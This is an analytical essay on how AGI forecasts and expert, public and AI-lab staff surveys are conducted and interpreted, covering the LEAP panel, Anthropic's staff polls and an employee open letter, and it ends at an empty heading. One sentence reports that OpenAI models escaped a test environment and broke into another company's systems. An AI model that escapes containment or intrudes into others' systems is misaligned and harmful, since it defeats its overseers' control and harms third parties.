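*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the AGI forecasts of individual people, so the changes it shows can't come from a change in who was asked. Several researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was an early attempt to track individuals with a survey, and compared the answers that 49 AI researchers gave in 2016 and 2019.

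The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. The institute asks the same people for new forecasts about every month and plans to continue until 2028. When the institute introduced the panel, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, almost three times as long as respondents took to complete the AI Impacts survey in 2023.

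Twenty of the industry members, about 6% of the experts, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The expert median therefore mostly reflects people outside the leading companies, and policy specialists influence it more than any other group. The institute chose people for their standing in their fields, so the panel is well informed, but there is no larger list of experts that it could represent.

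The mix of experts may not matter much, because the groups gave similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. But the test can miss fairly large differences, because with 76 people in one group and 68 in another, it would reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more. It also cannot show what staff at the leading companies think, since they were a quarter of the industry group.

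The panel's expectations rose between the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade (like credit cards), 8 a technology of the century (like electricity) and 9 a technology of the millennium (like agriculture). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89.

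The same people answered both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise, but dropouts could still distort it. The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the original panel, though some of the others may have missed the first wave rather than dropped out. If those who dropped out had lost interest in AI, the rise among the 264 would overstate the change in the whole panel. Even among the 264, three-quarters changed their answers by a point or less in either direction, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

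### The panel's first results

Few of LEAP's questions have resolved, but two early results suggest that panelists were too cautious. In the eighth wave, they forecast a measure that the research organisation METR calls the time horizon. It is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a success rate of 80%, the best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast and within 24 minutes of the other two.

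In an earlier wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question 14 years before that deadline. On this question, the median expert's Brier score is 0.16, the most confident quarter's is at most 0.04 and the least confident quarter's is at least 0.49. One event can't show which experts are better forecasters, but the panel's design will let the institute check whether the same people do well on later questions.

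A panel also makes it easier to compare groups, because every group answers the same questions. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from people who joined mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. They were mostly junior, expected advanced AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general forecast.

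### When a forecast of votes became a probability

LEAP's best-known early result was about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that the panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario matched reality best, with no "none of these" option.

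A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If p is the chance that the rapid scenario really is the best match, then

expected share of votes = p × (share who choose it if it is the best match) + (1 − p) × (share who choose it if it is not)

Suppose that 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it came true, and 15% would choose it if another scenario fitted better. An expected share of 23% then implies a probability of about 12% that the rapid scenario comes true. If everyone would agree on the right answer, the expected share and the probability would be equal. The panelists did not say how many would choose the rapid scenario in each case, so readers cannot calculate the probability from their answers.

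The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about votes is understandable because they can be counted, while how closely the world resembles a written scenario can't be measured directly. It would be simpler to ask each panelist for both the scenario's probability and the expected vote.

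In a later wave, superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post called them "bullish" when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it runs the site that helps to select superforecasters and argues for combining their work with AI.

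### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave, which the institute reported in June 2026, also covered AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

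The forecast includes a 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Assuming it does agree, the typical expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to remove that assumption gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so an even chance comes at around 2057. News reports could easily shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the 20% chance.

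This is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI should be harder to reach because it includes physical work. The surveys differ in many ways, including who answered. LEAP also requires most panelists to agree, which may happen years after the event. The institute did not report an earlier answer to the same question, so it is unclear how much the panel's view had changed by spring 2026.

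### Which way the errors run

Since 2022, surveyed experts have mostly been too cautious about tasks that a computer can do on its own and whose answers are easy to check. New respondents in 2022, the tournament's participants and LEAP's respondents all erred in this direction. Bringing every AI forecast forward by a fixed number of years would be a mistake, because the earliest forecasts for robots and games gave dates that were too soon and some heads of AI companies have been too optimistic. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

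No group has been reliably better at forecasting AI. In the tournament, experts underestimated AI less than superforecasters did. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave an earlier date for AGI than experts did and expected faster progress on METR's measure. They gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts put that date at 2030 and the public at 2037. If AI continues to advance faster than most people expect, the superforecasters will look better on that question. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, but LEAP's are not necessarily the same people who took part in the tournament.

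### From benchmark scores to catastrophe

Purchasing managers' answers are useful partly because economists can check them every month. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and each year without it is only weak evidence. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the years, and either the tournament's experts were right to give AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 or the superforecasters were right to give it 0.38%. Ten years without extinction would then raise the odds that the superforecasters were right by about a third of one percent.

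Even for smaller disasters, it takes many cases to check whether a probability is accurate. To distinguish a true risk of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need around 200 comparable and independent cases. There have not yet been 200 occasions on which AI could have caused a global catastrophe, and such occasions would not be independent of each other.

Accuracy on near events can still correct part of a risk estimate. A simple way to break it down is

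risk by 2100 = chance that highly capable AI exists by then × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Someone who puts the first figure at 50% and the second at 10% calculates a risk of 5%. If the proofs of 2026 convince them that such AI is 90% likely, the risk rises to 9%. But the second figure depends on whether people can control the systems, how governments respond and what the systems try to do, and mathematics competitions don't test any of these. Faster progress might raise the second figure by leaving less time to prepare, or lower it if AI helps with safety research.

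The 5% probability that AI Impacts found for an extremely bad outcome does not depend directly on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, because the question assumed that HLMI would exist. Even if respondents were wrong about its date by decades, that would not be a reason to change the 5%.

Estimates of risk and forecast dates do not seem to move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median did not change. Perhaps respondents thought an earlier arrival would not change the danger. They may also have picked a number to express how worried they were, much as Alexander suspects they picked time spans that sounded reasonable.

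Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change such estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but a good record of predicting benchmark results seems unlikely to protect them from it.

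Forecasts of lesser harms would be a better test. About half of the questions Epoch AI examined concerned real-world effects, including cyberattacks that use AI and cases of people losing control of AI systems. Such events are closer to a catastrophe than test scores are, and enough of them may occur for forecasters to build a track record. If the people who foresaw them also gave consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction, that would be some reason to prefer their estimates. But a forecaster could be right about many small failures and still misjudge whether one could grow into a disaster.

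## Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Most surveys of experts include few employees of the leading AI companies. Only 20 of LEAP's original panelists worked for one. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff what they expected of AI, and 1,334 answered. A polling company asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff may know something that the public doesn't, or they might have given the same answer wherever they worked. Anthropic has also used much smaller staff polls for a more consequential purpose, as evidence on whether a new model could replace a junior researcher.

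### Whom the two surveys reached

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, describes how both surveys worked. The polling company, Morning Consult, used an online panel that people sign up for themselves. It collected separate samples on eight days between 11 and 23 August and received 16,395 completed questionnaires. About a third came from people who had already answered, and removing these left 10,980. Morning Consult then weighted the answers by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income.

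The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and covered every department. Its results are unweighted. If it went to every employee, the response rate depends on Anthropic's headcount that week, and published figures differ. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's stock market filing, which lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Inc. Russia gives "more than 3,500". The 1,334 respondents are 25% of 5,300 and 38% of 3,500.

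If Anthropic's workforce grew at a steady percentage rate between the two dates in the filing, it had about 4,600 employees in mid-August, and the response rate was 29%. By the same estimate, it had 3,500 employees around the end of April, so that figure may have been out of date by August.

The 29% response rate is about twice what AI Impacts achieved in 2023, but some 3,300 employees did not answer. If people who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share of staff who expected one would be 84%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 77%. They would have to be 16 times as likely for the true share to match the public's 39%. Staff who answered also said that AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, on average, compared with 28% among US workers. For the whole company to match US workers, the employees who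 didn't answer would have to average about 9%. Self-selection among staff may have widened the gap with the public a little, but it can't explain the whole gap.

US adults in the public survey could choose "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis leaves those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

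### Agreement about the present

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. They were to consider only what was technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI for it. The table combines figures from Sacher and colleagues, Park, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

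| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| It will be able to by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| It will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
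| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (users at work) | 59% |

Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

The public's view changed more on the Nobel question than on any other. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September. The rise is too large to be chance in samples of this size, though the second survey may have reached a different mix of people.

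About 65% of staff thought AI could not yet produce a scientific study on its own but would be able to by 2027, a forecast that anyone can soon check. If Anthropic asks the same people in early 2028 what AI can do "now", it will learn whether they were right by their own standard, which avoids the usual dispute over what counts as success. It would have to ask the same people because the company is growing so fast that most respondents to a new poll would be newcomers.

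### What using AI explains

Staff at Anthropic use AI far more than most people do, and people who use it expect more from it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic staff.

Anthropic's staff and Americans who don't use AI are 68 points apart. Americans who use AI regularly fall between them, 28 points from non-users and 40 points from staff. Using AI might account for the 28-point difference, but some of it probably exists because people who expect great things of AI are more likely to try it.

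Occupation explains even less of the gap. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, only five points more than workers in general. Those who regularly used AI expected 40%. This last group resembles Anthropic's staff in both job and habits, but its forecast was still 35 points below theirs, compared with 47 points for workers in general.

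"Regular use" covers a wide range, however. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every morning is a regular user. At the other end of the range, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. If expectations keep rising with the amount of use, a comparison that groups all regular users together will underestimate the effect of use.

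Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, its AI model, fits that idea. According to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, more than a third of them expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Those who handed over more of their work to Claude expected it to take on more in the coming year. Their answers seem much closer to those of Anthropic's staff than to those of the US workers in the table, although they, too, had chosen to use Claude and to answer a survey about it. To find out how much of this comes from using AI, researchers would need to give capable agents to randomly chosen workers for six months and ask everyone in the experiment the same questions before and after.

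### Whether staff know more

Anthropic's staff have the advantage of being able to try the company's unreleased models. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, relaying a Business Insider article, lists this as a possible reason for the gap, along with larger budgets for AI tools and the greater share of Americans in physical and service jobs.

TecnoAndroid makes a good argument against giving too much weight to staff's access to unreleased models. If staff had seen those models do remarkable things, they should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does. But the two groups nearly agree about how well today's AI handles complex tasks, and disagree about the speed of progress.

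The argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the two groups may have arrived at the same 25% in different ways. Some Americans who say AI can carry out a scientific study have probably never seen it used for one, while an engineer at Anthropic may have a demanding idea of what a study involves. Second, the useful information may be about how fast the models are improving. An employee who has tested four successive models on the same problem has seen how much each one improved, even if the latest still can't solve it.

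Staff have first-hand knowledge of how AI has changed their own workplace. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives figures from the employment report for December 2025 to May 2026. Code commits (saved changes to software) per engineer rose about fivefold, contracts processed per legal employee about threefold, deals closed per salesperson 70%, and hires per recruiter 40%. These are records of what happened. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

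The records also show why it is risky to infer a faster company from faster tasks. Engineers save five times as many changes, but that does not make them five times as productive, and output grew less in jobs that depend more on other people. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

Anthropic fed each person's answers on five subjects (capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time saved and the ease with which displaced workers find new jobs) into an economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved accounted for more of the gap than answers on any other subject, according to Park. A salesperson who drafts emails in a quarter of the time knows how much faster that task has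 become, but this is poor evidence of how fast an economy that includes farms, hospitals and building sites will grow.

### Who joins the company

People who doubt that AI will amount to much seldom apply to Anthropic. AI Impacts earlier made the same point about researchers who specialise in AGI. The company's hiring may add to this selection. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that in 2024 hiring managers noted candidates' experience with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs and 7% for others. By 2026 those shares had risen to roughly 15% and 28%. These are still a minority of assessments, so people's decisions about whether to apply probably matter more than the company's choices among applicants.

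The workforce had tripled in a year, so at least two-thirds of the staff had been there for less than twelve months and had had little time to learn from unreleased models. It seems likely that many arrived with high expectations, though they may also have learned fast.

A rough calculation supports this. Technical employees made up 56% of the workforce. If the respondents had the same mix and every technical employee among them expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, about 80% of the others must have expected one too for the total to reach 91%. Even if 70% of the respondents were technical, at least 70% of the rest must have expected one. So recruiters, lawyers and salespeople at Anthropic were far more confident than the public about the future of scientific research, though most of them have no special knowledge of the subject. They could have picked up this confidence from their colleagues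 or had it before they joined.

The best evidence on selection comes from people who don't work at Anthropic. In September the company put a short version of the questions on its website, and 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered within 48 hours. Their median answers implied growth of 12.5% in 2030, which is 7.1 points above the US public and covers about 61% of the gap between the public and the staff. Most of these visitors presumably had no access to unreleased models, no Anthropic colleagues and no shares in the company, but unlike the public, they had gone to an AI company's website and answered questions about the economics of AI.

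The comparison is rough because the visitors lived in many countries, answered a shorter questionnaire, and were shown Anthropic's economic scenarios on the page, which may have raised their answers. Some may also have worked in AI. But it suggests that a large part of the gap comes from interest in the subject, and whatever goes along with that interest, rather than from inside knowledge.

Anthropic could separate selection from learning by asking new employees these questions in their first week and again a year later. If newcomers start at 91%, selection explains most of the gap. If they start near 60% and rise, working at the company changes what people expect, though it would remain unclear whether they had seen evidence or adopted their colleagues' opinions.

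### Money and loyalty

Anthropic published the survey on 16 October 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public ten days later. At the end of June, its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, an average of about $18.5 million for each of 5,300 employees. The options are not spread evenly, and some may belong to people who have left, but many respondents had a great deal of money that depended on the future of AI.

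Employees whose savings and careers depend on a belief may find it hard to doubt. This problem is more likely than deliberately slanted answers, since one employee's reply to an internal poll can't move a share price. Most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, up from 4.2%, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. A company would not want its employees to tell a worried public this, although it does make the product sound powerful.

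Social pressure may influence staff's answers more than money does. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted in a speech at Oxford that people and AI would together make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Three months later the company asked its staff whether AI would be capable of one by 2030, so an employee who answered "no" was disagreeing with a founder. Some sceptics may have kept quiet or gone along with the majority if the August poll identified them. An earlier staff survey about AI use, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name.

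The website visitors also gave high answers despite having no apparent stake, which limits how much either motive can explain. Former employees who have sold all their shares would be a better comparison, because they had the same access and passed the same interviews but no longer gain if investors think well of the company.

### Pew's experts and the public

In 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written or presented work for AI conferences, along with 5,410 US adults, and published the comparison in April 2025. Pew found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The figures were 84% and 44% for medical care, and 69% and 21% for the economy, according to a Stanford University report cited in Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI*. Pew's Eileen Yam called the difference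 "night and day" in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin.

A wide gap therefore already existed two years before Anthropic's survey between AI experts from many employers and everyone else. But Pew asked whether AI's effects would be good, while Anthropic asked what AI would be able to do. Someone who expects AI to win a Nobel Prize may still fear its effects.

The two surveys found opposite differences between insiders and the public on jobs. In Pew's, 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. In Anthropic's, the staff expected much higher unemployment than the public did. The questions and dates differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "AI insiders" as a group with one outlook. Anthropic's staff expect AI to do far more within four years, and in both of its samples, people who expected AI to do more of their own work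 also expected higher unemployment, with a link of about equal strength. Pew's experts may have had a slower and gentler change in mind.

Answers also differed by type of employer within Pew's sample. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 39% of those at private companies. Access, selection and stake could each explain that gap too, so surveying people from many employers does not remove the problem with surveying one company's staff.

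### Polls of 16 and 18 people

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each major model that describes the model's abilities and risks. Under the safety policy it followed in 2025, one threshold for stricter safeguards was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Automated tests were once enough to show that models fell well short of this threshold. When models began to pass most of those tests, the company began surveying its staff.

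In November 2025, Anthropic polled 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. In February 2026, it polled 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given better software around it. According to the system card, none of the 16 thought it could, and Anthropic's decision rested mainly on this poll.

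Anthropic arrived at that zero after contacting five of the 16, who had originally said that the model could already do the job or probably would within three months. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed to contradict this, for example that the model was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. Each of the five turned out to have had a different or easier threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

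The contradictions were a good reason to check the answers, but Anthropic went back only to the people who had said "yes". People can also say "no" by mistake, perhaps because they imagine an unusually able junior researcher or forget the three months of improvements. If two of the other 11 had done this, a follow-up with everyone would have ended with two "yes" answers out of 16. Both the people who followed up and the people they questioned worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

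Anthropic's next poll, in April 2026, asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation with the respondents, as earlier numbers had, but it didn't hold one this time.

| Model | Polled | "Yes" or at least an even chance, at first | After follow-up |
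|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 5 (28%) | no follow-up |

Nearly all of the apparent rise from none to five in the reported results comes from a change in procedure. The first answers hardly differ between the surveys. A new questionnaire similarly produced the apparent collapse of virtual reality in the GDC survey.

Choosing heavy users was reasonable because they know best where a model fails, but they probably also find it most useful. With only 16 people, even a random sample of the technical staff could have produced a result of zero when as many as 17% of the staff believed that the model could do the job. The share of employees who hold a view is also only indirect evidence of what a model can do. In a direct test, the model and several new researchers would do the same month of work, and senior staff would judge the results without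 knowing who had done what.

The staff's answers suited Anthropic in both kinds of survey. A "no" in the system-card polls made it easier to release a model, and high expectations for 2030 made the business look valuable. But staff who honestly believed that AI still fell short and was improving fast would have given the same answers, so the pattern doesn't show whether the company's interests influenced them.

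### How well people judge their own speed

In the system-card polls, staff also estimated how much more productive the models made them. For Opus 4.5, the median answer was a 100% gain, or twice as productive, and the mean was 220%. For Opus 4.6, the median was still 100% but the mean fell to 152%, with answers between 30% and 700%. The fall probably reflects the small size of the poll, in which a few enthusiasts can shift the mean, since a better model is unlikely to have helped less. Without the one answer of 700%, the mean for Opus 4.6 would have been about 115%. The median may have stayed the same because people like to say "twice as fast".

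It is also unclear what such numbers measure. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to the common measures of how much AI speeds up current work and what fraction of the work it does, because AI changes which work a company takes on. For example, one of Anthropic's salespeople used AI to build a customised dashboard in three or four hours, and would probably have gone without one otherwise. Counting the dashboard as work done by AI raises AI's share, even though AI has taken over none of the old tasks.

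The objection applies to another result of the August survey, in which the median employee said that AI already did 51% of the work needed to build a leading model and would do 80% by the end of 2027. It applies less to the question about employees' own jobs, which specified current work.

METR has tested directly whether people can judge their own speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

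AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about programmers today. The misjudgement is more likely to last, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI and compare the two. Time spent waiting for an AI system may also feel shorter than time spent typing.

An error of that size would shrink the staff's reported savings but not eliminate them. METR's programmers thought the work took 80% of the usual time when it took 119%, so the true figure was about one and a half times what they believed. The same correction would turn "a quarter of the time", the answer 59% of Anthropic's staff gave, into 37% of the time, still a large saving. In the system-card polls, it would turn "twice as productive" into about a third more productive.

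METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and had problems with self-selection. It reported in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

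The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most. Suppose a programmer has 60 tasks that AI does in half the time and 40 where it makes no difference. The average saving is 30%. If the programmer leaves half of the 60 out of the experiment, 30 of them remain alongside the other 40, and the measured average drops to 21%.

METR measured a raw time saving of 18% for programmers who had returned from the first study and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, but that its data are too weak to show how much larger. Self-selection probably raises the expectations recorded in AI surveys, but in this study it lowered the measured benefit.

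An experiment of this kind would be even harder to run at Anthropic, where few employees would agree to work without their agents. The company could instead choose at random which teams get each new model first, and compare how many projects they and the other teams finish in the weeks before everyone has it. Employees would not have to give up AI or guess how much time it had saved.

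## Petitions, anonymous surveys and resignations at AI companies

Anthropic can poll its own employees, but outsiders who want to know what people at several AI labs think have no staff list from which to draw a random sample. They have to rely on a petition, a couple of anonymous surveys, public resignations and some interviews, and most of the people in these came forward themselves. This evidence is still useful, because a petition shows the minimum number of people who agree with it, and interviews can explain why people hold their views, which percentages don't show.

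### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that there is a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". According to Allwork.Space, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

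The letter had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day and 1,171 soon after. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that it does not call for anyone to pause or slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they don't want a pause. Some signers clearly want more than the letter requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". One of Gao's colleagues signed but opposes stopping.

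The wording made this range possible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises the organisers for separating preparation from action, for writing "pace" instead of "pause", and for not spelling out how bad the worst outcome could be. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the result is too soft, and points out that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to AI models that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity. People who put the chance of disaster anywhere from 1% to 50% could sign. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for a modest request, but they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the signers think AI is.

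### The share who signed at each company

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), with 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. For each company, the table divides the number of signers in this copy by the headcount that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day, as quoted by thezvi.

| Company | Signers | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
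|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not known |

The headcounts are less reliable than the signature counts. Anthropic's stock market filing lists 5,300 employees at the end of September, so LinkedIn's higher figure for July must be too high, perhaps because it includes contractors and people who have left. If the company grew at a steady rate, it had about 4,500 employees in late July, 12% of whom signed. If LinkedIn overstates OpenAI's headcount by the same proportion, 3.9% of OpenAI's employees signed.

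The headcount of 10,219 used for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind's own staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9%. Meta's signers also include a content producer and an engineer in its virtual reality division. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, so its 62 signers are well under 1% of its workforce, though the share may be much higher in its AI teams.

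### Why a signature count gives only a minimum

If 12% of Anthropic's employees signed and meant it, at least 12% support the request. The other 88% may support it, oppose it or never have heard of it, so the worst-case bounds on support are 12% and 100%. A survey with a 12% response rate would have bounds just as wide, but it would also record some people who disagree, which a petition can't do.

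The count combines two unknowns:

share who signed = share who support the request × share of supporters who signed

If every supporter at Anthropic signed the letter, support there was 12%. If half of them signed, it was 24%, and if a quarter signed, it was 48%. The share of supporters who signed depends on whether they saw the letter in time, thought a signature would help and felt safe giving one.

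Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's share was three to four times OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that support for the request differed by as much. Support could have been 60% at both companies, with one supporter in five signing at Anthropic and about one in nineteen at OpenAI.

Willingness to sign probably differed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, and the company officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it too, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed. An endorsement makes signing safe for people who agree, but it may also put pressure on people who don't, especially in a small team whose leader has signed. If one Anthropic signer in ten signed only to fit in, the minimum for sincere support drops from 12% to just under 11%.

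The public endorsements and news coverage seem to have added few names after the first day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the total was above 1,300 by September, so nearly nine in ten signers had joined by the first evening. But staff may have known before the letter came out which executives supported it. They had also just learned that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That incident may have made people more worried, or made worried people more willing to say so.

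Each visible name can also make the next signature easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described an extreme case of this influence in 1978. In a version with 100 employees who all agree with a letter, the first signs whatever happens, the second signs if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, until all 100 have signed. If the second employee instead waited for two signatures, only one person would ever sign, although opinion in the company would be the same. Organisers can weaken this effect by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once.

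Almost a quarter of the first-day signers stayed anonymous, even though the request was mild and two of the largest employers had endorsed it. Most of them might not have signed a letter that required names. Other supporters may not have signed at all because they didn't trust even the organisers with their identity.

The prominence of the signers is weak evidence of what less senior staff think. According to thezvi, about 4% of all staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but a far higher share of the best-known people did, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Senior staff may be more worried than junior staff, or they may have received more requests to sign.

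The organisers of a future letter could gather better evidence with little extra effort. They could email a random selection of staff, offer them a box for "I have read this and do not support it", and show the existing signatures to only half of those emailed. The box would identify some of the opposition, and comparing the two halves would show how much seeing other people's names affects whether staff sign.

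### An anonymous survey that must also keep outsiders out

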